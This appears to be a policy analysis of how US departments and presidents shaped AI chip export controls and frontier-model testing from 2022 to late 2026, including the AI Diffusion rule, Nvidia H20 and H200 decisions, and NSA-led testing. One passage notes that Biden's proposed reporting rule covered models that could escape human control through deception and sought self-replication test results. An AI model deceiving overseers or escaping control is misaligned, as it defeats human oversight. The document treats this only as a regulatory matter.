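The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is part of the president's Office of Management and Budget. Under a 1993 executive order, it reviews important draft regulations before departments publish them. The order exempts most rules on military and foreign affairs but not those on exports of nondefense goods, so it covers BIS's chip rules. OIRA normally has up to 90 days to circulate a draft to other departments and collect their comments. If department heads still disagree, the president settles the dispute or asks the vice president to do so.

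OIRA gets involved only after one department has drafted the regulation. It has nothing to review when the government changes policy without changing a regulation, as in both decisions on Nvidia's H20 chip. Commerce also stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion rule by issuing a press release, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

### How Biden's staff overruled Commerce

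The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes a strong coordinator in Tarun Chhabra, an NSC official. He secured the cooperation of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, with the backing of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. President Biden had approved the first chip controls by early 2022, months before BIS published them.

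Commerce wanted narrower controls than the White House did. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, recalls in the WIRED article *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* that the White House pushed to restrict more items. In 2023 officials argued for months over which chips Nvidia could still sell to China. Commerce proposed allowing a chip roughly equal to the A800, which Nvidia had modified to comply with the 2022 rule. According to one of The Wire China's sources, the other three departments and the White House rejected the idea.

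Commerce then published the stricter rule. Its Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had lost the argument over the threshold but supported other parts of the rule, including its extension to more countries. The White House settled the disagreement before BIS published anything, and Commerce accepted the result, so the dispute didn't lead to a reversal.

### Drafting the AI Diffusion rule

In 2024 the main dispute was over how tightly to limit exports of American chips to countries other than China. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the AI Diffusion rule, told The Wire China that the more American chips there are abroad, the more likely it is that some will reach China, but that tight limits could leave markets open to Chinese companies.

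The disagreement centred on the Persian Gulf, where Microsoft had agreed a $1.5 billion deal with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and needed export licences for it. CNAS's *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024), a commentary from a Washington research institute, reported "deep ambivalence" within the administration as security officials reviewed the licences. As the title suggests, officials could share the goal of beating China and still disagree about selling chips to the Emirates.

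In December 2024 the administration was still undecided on two measures, a cap on the computing power each country could buy and export controls on AI models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), another research institute. Sullivan had promised that a "new global approach" would come before Biden left office. The rule issued in January 2025 contained both measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the rule a compromise between spreading American technology abroad and keeping the most capable systems under the physical control of the United States and its closest allies.

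The rule's supporters are easier to identify than the departments that resisted it. The White House announced the rule in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and said the world's AI should run "on American rails". Estevez publicly defended the chip controls the next day, as The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025) reported. Commerce's earlier caution about China doesn't show that it opposed worldwide licensing, since in 2023 Raimondo had favored covering more countries.

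Grant, in *Commerce AI Diffusion Export Rule*, called the consultation between departments "rushed", and Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret. Officials had to finish before the new president took office. Any agreement between the departments bound only the officials who had made it, and most of the senior ones left office within days.

### A smaller Council in 2025

In April 2025 President Trump fired David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, whom he had appointed months earlier. The dismissal followed Trump's meeting with Laura Loomer, a far-right activist. The administration later closed Feith's directorate, which had helped design the chip controls under Biden, and replaced it with a team working on supply chains. In July the State Department closed an office that had helped coordinate chip and AI policy.

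A State Department spokesperson said its reorganization had streamlined decisions without harming core capabilities. Former officials told The Wire China that the cuts had removed expertise and left policy to a few people, particularly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. Some of them had built the system Trump was dismantling, so they had reasons to value it highly, but the closures themselves are not in dispute.

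Sacks wanted wider sales of American technology. In May 2025, he wrote on X that the AI Diffusion rule "must go", and five days later Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. His influence probably mattered, though many others in the administration also disliked the rule, and the compliance deadline was close. The administration agreed to drop the rule, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that month that "multiple competing factions" in the administration had not settled what should replace it.

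Sacks and Commerce also disagreed about how many advanced chips China could make. In June 2025 Commerce told lawmakers that China would make only about 200,000 that year, far fewer than it needed. In August Sacks criticized Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. Officials who think China is short of chips will expect a ban to hurt it, while those who expect China to start exporting will worry about losing customers to it. NSC staff could have made the two sides compare their estimates before either reached the president.

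### The H20 and a 15 percent share

Nvidia's lobbyists had struggled under Biden, but under Trump its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dealt directly with the president. In July 2025 the government promised to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In August, Trump agreed that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell the H20 and a similar AMD chip there if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds.

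At a press conference on August 11, Trump called the H20 "obsolete". Two analysts told The Wire China that this description closely resembled Nvidia's private talking points. When reporters asked about selling China a weakened version of a much newer chip, Trump said he thought Huang was "coming to see me again about that".

Trade talks are a second possible explanation. In May the United States restricted exports of chip design software to China because Beijing was holding back rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Washington lifted those restrictions in July, after Beijing agreed to resume some sales. The promise on the H20 came the same month, and The Wire China found that the administration had become willing to trade away new export controls for rare earths. The lobbying and the trade talks favored the same outcome, so it is hard to tell how much each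 contributed.

Some officials told The Wire China that the deals with Nvidia and AMD came from a vacuum inside the government, which left technology policy towards China to the president's whim, rather than from a deliberate change of strategy. An unnamed Trump official defended the deals by pointing out that the H20 had needed no licence under Biden and now needed one. Neither explanation depends on one department defeating another.

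The revenue share raised legal problems because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for processing licence applications. By late August officials had not issued a regulation to collect the share Trump had set, although BIS had already approved licences for some Chinese customers. Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the company could therefore ship some chips without paying.

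### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump raised the government's share to 25 percent for the more powerful H200, and officials avoided the ban on export taxes by collecting the money as an import tariff. There is less evidence about how he reached this decision. Nvidia had lobbied hard for it, and Caputo and Curi reported that Huang's case for selling China weaker chips had largely persuaded both Trump and Lutnick. Trump had also agreed to a trade truce with Xi Jinping a few weeks earlier, which gave him a reason to avoid new disputes, but this doesn't show that the H200 was part of the deal.

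The security argument for the sales has not held up well. Tang and Tran found that the policy did not seem to be slowing China's efforts to replace American chips, and that the government had never settled what its controls were ultimately meant to achieve. A coordinating body would normally settle that aim first, because departments can't judge whether a sale helps until they know what the policy is for.

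Even cabinet members have described Trump's position inconsistently. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). But 11 months earlier Trump had approved sales of the H200, a better chip. Bessent may have been speaking loosely, but an official who took him literally would have refused licences that BIS was granting.

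### The draft rule that Commerce withdrew

By early 2026 the government had still not replaced the AI Diffusion rule. On February 26 OIRA's website listed a submission from BIS called "AI Action Plan Implementation". BIS submitted it as a final rule, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the federal regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News. In an earlier entry in the government's list of planned regulations, BIS had said it would remove parts of the AI Diffusion rule and issue a "more streamlined framework".

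On March 13 the website showed that Commerce had withdrawn the draft. *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the notice gave no reason. *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) adds that the website described the review by other departments as complete.

The draft's contents are known from leaks. *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* describes a document, seen by Reuters, under which foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments. For exports of 200,000 chips or more, the draft included a possible requirement that foreign countries invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes lighter treatment for orders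 of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

Evidence of a dispute comes from unnamed officials. On March 5, Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls. Another official called the draft a "very, very early set of ideas". After the draft was withdrawn, a former official told Reuters that the withdrawal "likely" reflected differing views within the administration. This was an informed guess and did not identify the departments that objected.

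The claim that the draft was an early set of ideas is hard to believe. According to Axios' source, the draft was 129 pages long, was BIS's sixth version, and could not have left Commerce without Lutnick's signature. Departments don't usually submit early ideas to OIRA as final rules. Commerce probably considered the draft nearly ready, and someone with more authority disagreed. The source also said the budget office had until March 12 to return the other departments' comments, and Commerce withdrew the draft the next day.

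Pressure from outside could also explain the withdrawal. People in the chip industry called the draft "diffusion 2.0", and Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 percent on the day its contents leaked. Saif Khan, who had helped to design Biden's controls, thought the draft could help keep chips from spreading but objected to its worldwide licence requirements. He worried that the administration wanted them as leverage over allies. Axios reported that Trump saw chip exports as a bargaining tool in talks with individual countries. If so, he might have disliked a general rule even if every department had supported it, because fixed terms would leave him less to bargain with.

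At the same time, Commerce was promoting AI exports. On March 16, three days after the withdrawal, its International Trade Administration invited American companies to propose packages of chips, models and other AI technology for sale abroad. BIS's draft would have made foreign buyers seek permission for many of the same chips. The two offices answer to the same Secretary, so coordination can fail inside a department as well as between departments.

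### Who has the last word

The best evidence that presidents drive chip policy comes from comparing Biden and Trump. Commerce was the least strict department in the 2023 dispute over Nvidia's chips and again in November 2026. Under Biden, the White House sided with the stricter departments, and the rules tightened. Trump made deals with Nvidia himself, and the rules for China loosened. If Commerce's position stayed roughly the same throughout, it can't explain the change in policy. The comparison would be stronger if we knew what each department advised on the H20 and the H200.

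Huang's access also supports this view, because he didn't need a department to present his case for him. Catalini and Rugaber report in *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split* that he was at the White House again on September 29, 2026, to discuss AI safety, and that Trump gave him a National Medal of Science the following month.

Departments can influence what reaches the president and what happens after he decides. According to Caputo and Curi, on November 5, 2026, the cabinet members who had met to discuss suspected chip diversion went on to the Oval Office. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who supported tighter controls, and then told the cabinet members to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick reportedly offered to "develop some options and come back", and the others told him that the president had already decided. When the article appeared six days later, Commerce had still not acted.

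But one official also said that Lutnick had previously met Trump alone to change his mind about the controls. Colleagues who had attended only the first meeting would not have known whether Trump had changed his mind after approving action in May or August, so they could not have told whether Lutnick was following the president's latest instruction or ignoring a decision. Commerce did not immediately comment on these claims.

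The White House bypassed Commerce later that month by letting Treasury and the NSC write the new rule on overseas data centers. A department therefore controls the drafting only until the president lets someone else do it. However, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reported that the rule gives Commerce Secretary Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. Lutnick, who had resisted tighter controls, will therefore help decide how strict the new ones are.

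## Who has authority over frontier AI models

The chip rules limit who can buy compute, but no licensing system covers the models that companies train with it. President Biden put the Commerce Department in charge of frontier models and required their developers to report to it. President Trump ended the reporting requirement and later gave the leading role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. Departments could fight over models as they do over chips, but the clearest reversal so far came from a change of president.

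### Executive Order 14110 and its threshold

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

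The order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H100 chips would take 117 days to perform that many. Chips rarely run at full speed in training, and at 40 percent of full speed a developer would need 25,000 H100s to finish in the same time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

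Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. That capacity is equal to about 101,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, such a cluster could train a model to the 10²⁶-operation threshold in less than 12 days.

Commerce could change these figures after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but it did not need their approval. The figures in the order applied until Commerce set its own, so the reporting requirement held even if Commerce did nothing.

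### The proposed reporting rule

A president can't make private companies report just by signing an order, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information to assess whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS used this power on January 26, 2024 to send developers a mandatory survey. In September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent (Federal Register, 2024).

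The rule would have required companies to tell BIS every quarter about any training run above the 10²⁶ threshold that they planned for the next six months, and to answer BIS's follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Because "all or virtually all" models then in use fell below the threshold, the rule would have applied mostly to future ones.

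The rule covered dangers that the chip controls address only indirectly. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model included models that could escape human control through deception, and BIS wanted the results of any tests for self-replication. But BIS could not have ordered a company to run a test or delay a release.

Some critics thought Biden was misusing the Act. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that an emergency law should not be used for peacetime purposes unrelated to defense production (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). BIS had previously used the power mainly for one-off surveys, including one of the AI industry in 1994, and never for indefinite reporting.

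Bullock found the legal objection weak, because Congress had widened the Act's definition of national defense to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. The companies best placed to sue also seemed willing to report. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration scrapped it.

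### Revocation on the first day

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. It was one of 78 Biden actions he cancelled in a single order, reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). BIS had not issued a final reporting rule, so there was no regulation to repeal.

This was a reversal under the test applied to the chip rules, because the models had not become less capable since 2023 and no event had removed the reasons for collecting reports. The president needed no department's approval, and no department could have blocked the decision.

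However, some policies can remain in force after a new president takes office. The same order gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's security memoranda to cancel. One of these, National Security Memorandum-25, covered AI in defense and intelligence, and Trump did not replace it until June 2026.

### Commerce's testing center

Commerce also tests models through an office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created the office as the AI Safety Institute. The office cannot require companies to submit models, so it relies on voluntary agreements.

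In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the center kept its main job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave it the task of resisting foreign rules that burdened American companies.

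OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models to the center by June 2026, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. By October the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the center. The test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. About 30 frontier models answered roughly half of the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could be dangerous.

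A regulator might use such a result to demand better safeguards, but the Commerce center can only share it with the developer and other officials.

### The NSA takes the lead

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on testing models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, were to design a classified test and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Commerce, which had led the work under Biden, has only a consulting role on the framework and isn't named among those the director must consult about individual models.

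Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to "other trusted partners". These partners may get a model well before the public does, though several news reports described the period as 30 days before public release.

Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21 but called it off. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) attributes the delay to reported calls from technology executives and David Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI adviser. It describes the May version as broader than the signed one, whereas *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two nearly identical. Both could be right if the main change was to the review period, which officials cut from 90 days to 30, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful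 AI Models*.

The May delay resembles the chip decisions in which people outside the departments reached Trump directly. Neither account of the delay identifies a department that objected.

It is hard to judge how the framework works. The White House announced on August 3 that it was complete but did not publish it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and the text was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Between those dates, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

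The NSA knows more than Commerce about cyberattacks and can handle classified tests. That is reason enough to give it the lead, so the move does not prove that Commerce lost a fight. But the move has narrowed the range of risks that the government's main program covers. The NSA's test covers cyber capabilities, while Biden's reporting rule also covered biological weapons and escape from human control. Commerce's center still tests for biological and chemical risks.

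### Energy's part in testing

Executive Order 14110 directed the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether AI models could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or attack power systems. The department was an obvious choice for the nuclear tests because its laboratories hold the weapons data needed to tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one.

Trump's June order does not mention Energy. Energy's current role comes mainly from a separate directive to the security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum the same month. Energy is to develop AI for national security work and help companies protect their most advanced technology from theft. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence are to write standard test methods for security agencies. Trump addressed the memorandum to 15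 officials, including the Secretaries of Energy and the Treasury, but not the Secretary of Commerce.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department has power over AI companies because it buys their products. In early 2026 it clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove the company from military work. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic, including the NSA, which is part of Hegseth's own department.

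The June memorandum supports Hegseth's position on the general question. It states that no company may have the power to disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on, and it tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. But Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads each apply these rules to their own systems and can grant exceptions of up to a year. One agency could therefore drop a company while another kept it, without either breaking the rules.

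The dispute was between a department and a supplier rather than between two departments, but it could still affect safety testing. A developer that has lost its military contracts has less reason to give its next model to the NSA, and the government can't compel it to.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

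Trump said that consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies would be consulted, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, will also lead the White House's discussions of domestic technology and economic policy on AI (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). This is unusual work for an intelligence director, whose office normally coordinates spying and analysis.

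The task force can advise Trump and press departments to agree, much as a strong National Security Council staff would. But a presidential task force has no legal power over companies beyond the powers its members already have in their own jobs. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies, not AI developers, so he can't order a company to test a model or hold back a release.

He could have more influence over the tests themselves, because the June memorandum made his office and the NSA jointly responsible for the methods that security agencies use. That shared responsibility could also cause conflict, since the NSA belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, and Hegseth and Clayton could each try to direct its work on models.

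### Who can stop a release in December 2026

Under the June order and memorandum, no federal official can require a developer to test a model before releasing it. The order states that its testing section does not authorize any mandatory licence or approval. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also denied that it was overseeing models at all, saying that such "government overreach" would harm free speech and innovation.

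| Power | Who has it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for cyberattack capabilities, with classified methods | NSA, with Treasury and the cybersecurity agency | The developer must agree |
| Run unclassified tests, including for biological and chemical risks | Commerce's testing center | The developer must agree |
| Require tests of models that the government buys | The agency buying them | Applies only to that agency's use |
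| Require tests before a public release | No one under the 2026 directives | |
| Require developers to report incidents | No one under the 2026 directives | |
| Block a release | No one under the 2026 directives | |

Incident reporting is a particular gap. Under Biden's reporting system, companies would have told Commerce about dangerous behavior they found in testing. Trump's June order set up a clearinghouse under Treasury, but it collects software flaws, not cases of models misbehaving, and companies join it voluntarily. The June memorandum defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term, so it doesn't specify who should receive a report.

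The government can apply pressure informally. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, called the framework "voluntary in form" but thought it built significant institutions around the NSA. A company that wants federal contracts may not feel free to refuse. A president determined to stop a release could also look for authority in another statute, such as the Defense Production Act, and would probably have to defend that choice in court.

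### How this differs from chip licensing

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to its first outside partners on March 1. The developer volunteers for the framework, and the NSA gets access on January 30. By mid-February, testers find that the model can break into the control systems of power stations. NSA officials want a three-month delay, but Commerce officials think the developer's safeguards are good enough.

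The departments have no committee to vote on this and no deadline for settling it. They need neither, because the developer can go ahead on March 1 whatever they decide. If the same departments disagreed about a shipment of AI chips, the exporter would have to wait.

| | Chip licences | Reporting under Biden's order | Testing under Trump's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Export Control Reform Act and published regulations | An executive order and the Defense Production Act | An executive order and the developer's consent |
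| Who can hold things up | Any of four departments, until a higher official overrules it | No one, since reports did not stop a release | The developer, by declining to take part |
| Default outcome | The chips stay in the United States | The company reports and may release the model | The company may release the model |
| How a president can reverse it | By changing the regulations or telling BIS not to enforce them | By revoking the order | By revoking the order |

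The president can change model policy without any department's consent, so in veto-player terms it has a single decider and should be easy to reverse. The mandatory model reports were easy to reverse, and Trump ended them with one line in a list. By contrast, BIS took almost four months to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion rule on chips and 22 months to remove most of it from the regulations.

The voluntary tests have nevertheless lasted through a change of president and two changes of name. Companies had agreed to them, they cost little, and they could not block a product's release, so nobody had much reason to abolish them. A program with the power to delay a release would face more opposition, so its survival would be much stronger evidence that government testing can last.

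### What caused the changes

The January 2025 reversal came from a new president, as did the replacement of Biden's memorandum on security uses of AI, although that took 17 months. Lutnick's changes to the testing center also followed the election, but they altered its name and tone more than its work.

The June 2026 order is the main change within one presidency. The administration had ended compulsory reporting, and the order moved it towards reviewing models before release. The order looks more like an update than a reversal, because it followed growing concern about what frontier models could do in cyberattacks and did not restore the reporting requirement.

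No dispute between departments is documented as the cause of any of these changes, perhaps partly because so much of the testing is secret. Newspapers learned of the quarrels over chips from officials who leaked them and companies that lost sales, while a disagreement about a classified test would leave less public evidence. Departments also have less to fight over when none of them can stop a model's release. If Congress or a president created that power and divided it among several departments, disputes like those over chip licensing would probably follow.

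## Whether conflict between departments causes the swings

Departments were quarreling over AI chips in the same years that the government kept reversing its chip rules, but the quarrels may not have caused the reversals. The argument that they did has four premises:

- The departments want different things, and will go on doing so.
- Procedure gives them power over the outcome.
- Settlements do not bind the losers, who can reopen them.
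- The department that prevails changes more often than the underlying risk does.

If all four premises are true, the rules will swing even when the danger from Chinese access to chips hasn't changed. The last premise matters most, because policy stays steady if the same department wins every dispute.

### Lasting disagreement

Commerce and Defense have taken opposite sides in most of their known disputes since the Cold War, but individual positions have been less stable. The two departments swapped sides over Huawei in 2020, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued both for selling chips and for restricting them. In August 2025 he defended sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, saying he did not want Huawei to have "a digital Belt and Road" (Fortune, 2025), a reference to China's program of building infrastructure abroad. Fifteen months later he led the cabinet's push against companies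 suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent may see no contradiction, since a licensed sale of a weaker chip is different from smuggling a better one.

The causal argument can still hold if different departments disagree each time, as long as some disagree whenever an important decision comes up. This weaker premise is probably true. However, a president could prevent many of the disputes by appointing like-minded Secretaries, so the swings might not continue under every president.

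### Power over the outcome

State slowed the H200 licences and Commerce kept firms off the Entity List, so departments clearly have the power to delay policy. Delay produces deadlock rather than swings, and none of the three clear reversals depended on a vote in the licensing committees.

Besides causing delay, Commerce can loosen controls quickly if the president lets it. The other departments need Commerce or the White House to act for them. This difference could explain why all three reversals loosened the rules. If so, the cause would be Commerce's special position more than the sharing of authority among four departments.

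### Settlements that do not bind

The dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company, is the best evidence that departments reopen decisions they have lost. Caputo and Curi reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appeared to agree to the controls at the November 5 meeting, then muttered, "I need to check with the president." Their sources said that officials had repeatedly believed Commerce would impose the controls, and that each time nothing happened.

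In 2023, by contrast, Commerce lost the argument over which chips Nvidia could sell to China and then published the stricter rule. The licensing law was the same in both years, but Biden's White House stood by its decision. A Secretary who loses can always go back to the president, but whether that is worth doing depends on whether the president is willing to change the decision.

Lutnick's reported efforts also prolonged the existing policy instead of reversing it. Nobody has yet shown that any of the three reversals began when a department that had lost a dispute reopened the settlement.

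### Changing winners and a steady risk

The H20 chip is the clearest case of policy changing faster than the risk. On April 9, 2025, Oregon Public Broadcasting carried a report that the Trump administration had decided to let Chinese firms keep buying it (OPB, 2025). The government restricted sales to China later that month, then promised in July to license them.

The restriction counts as an update only if the government had never deliberately chosen to allow the sales. If the April 9 report was right, the restriction reversed a very recent decision. That would make four reversals, three of them within one presidency, and only this one would have tightened the rules.

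Concern about the H20 chip had grown after DeepSeek released its chatbot in January. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for controls on the chip. This concern explains why officials considered a restriction that spring, but not why they dropped the idea, imposed the restriction and then lifted it within about three months.

It is much harder to show that a different department won each time. Lutnick defended the sales in July, saying the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and Bessent defended them a month later. Secretaries normally support the president's decisions in public, so they may have disagreed in private, and the quarrel over Megaspeed had gone on for months before the press reported it. But nothing in the public record shows which department, if any,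 won in April and lost in July.

### What the rival explanations predict

Four other explanations could account for the same reversals. Each predicts different events before a reversal, and would be weakened if the evidence contradicted that prediction.

| Explanation | What should come before a reversal | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between departments | A different department wins the president's support | The departments agreed, or the president decided without them |
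| A new president | An inauguration | The president reversed his own decision |
| Bargaining with China | A Chinese offer or threat | The change mainly affected other countries |
| Industry lobbying | A company gains access to the people who decide | The industry opposed the change |
| Change in technology | A new chip, AI model or way around the rules | Officials treated similar buyers of the same chip differently |

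The change of president is the best explanation for the end of the AI Diffusion rule. Lobbying also fits, because chip companies had opposed the rule, but its effect is hard to separate from that of a new president when the new administration is more willing to listen to the industry. Bargaining with China fits poorly, because most of the countries that gained from the rule's end were elsewhere. Disagreement within the administration better explains why it took so long to agree on a replacement.

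A change of president can't explain the H20 reversal in July 2025, since Trump was already in office when the government imposed the restriction. Fox Business' *Nvidia's chips to China* attributes the reversal to a private meeting between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but also describes it as a concession in a deal for Chinese rare earths. Both accounts could be true. Trump may have needed something to offer Beijing, and Huang may have persuaded him that the H20 was a minor concession.

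Lobbying is a good explanation for the H200 decision. Lutnick said that Trump and Huang had discussed these sales more than a dozen times, according to Asianet Newsable. In Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025), published two weeks before the decision, Lutnick said Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would decide himself. He added that Trump understood Xi Jinping "the best", which suggests that relations with China mattered too. Some of those advisers probably disagreed, but Trump didn't need a department to argue for the sales because he had already heard Nvidia's case from Huang.

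| Explanation | AI Diffusion rule dropped, May 2025 | H20 restriction lifted, July 2025 | H200 sales allowed, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between departments | Possible, but little evidence | Possible, but little evidence | Possible, but little evidence |
| A new president | Fits well | Fails | Fits poorly |
| Bargaining with China | Fits poorly | Fits well | Fits |
| Industry lobbying | Fits | Fits well | Fits well |
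| Change in technology | Fails | Fails | Fits in part |

If the April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip was also a reversal, it is hard to explain by lobbying, because Nvidia opposed it. It could instead have been a bargaining move in the tariff war with China, which was under way at the time, or a delayed reaction to DeepSeek.

There have been so few reversals that almost any explanation can be made to fit most of them, so it helps to check the explanations against the tightening of November 2026 as well. Trump and Xi had met that September, while Senate Democrats were pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The administration restricted overseas data centers within two months of the meeting, although anyone who thought bargaining drove the policy would have expected restraint. A week later, it added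 Megaspeed and a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to the Entity List, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

Lobbying explains this episode better, because Nvidia's influence presumably fell when the scandal over Huang broke. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the data center rule the first policy response to that scandal. But officials are unlikely to have written such a detailed rule in a few days, so the scandal may have affected its timing more than its contents. Conflict between departments fits this episode better than any reversal in 2025, because the White House sided with the stricter departments and took the drafting away from Commerce.

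### Few disputes over ordinary licences

Only about 1 percent of licence applications have gone to the Operating Committee in recent years. If the departments' missions put them in constant conflict, there would probably be many more disputes.

The departments may disagree more often than the low rate suggests. Most lawsuits end in a settlement because both sides can guess what a court would decide, and the threat of a trial still affects the terms. Similarly, Commerce may add a condition because it expects Defense to object otherwise. Departments can also settle ordinary cases by following precedent, but there is no precedent when the government first decides whether China may have a new kind of chip.

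The figures are therefore evidence against the idea that shared review makes all export policy unstable, but they are compatible with serious conflict over a few large decisions. If departments conflict mainly over such decisions, they should have disputed H200 applications far more often than applications for older, familiar goods. A dispute rate near 1 percent for the H200 would be strong evidence against the claim that conflict between departments causes the swings, unless Commerce had bypassed the committee.

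### Countries where one ministry leads licensing

Japan has reversed export policy even though one ministry, the trade ministry METI, leads licensing there, which counts against the view that shared authority causes reversals. On July 1, 2019, METI announced tighter controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and screens. BSS's *Japan restricts chip, smartphone materials exports to South Korea* (2019) traces the decision to a dispute over South Korean court orders that Japanese companies compensate people forced to work for them during the Second World War, a matter Japan considered closed. In August, Japan also removed South Korea from its list of most trusted destinations, according to EY's *Japan announces stringent licensing procedures for exports to Korea* (2019).

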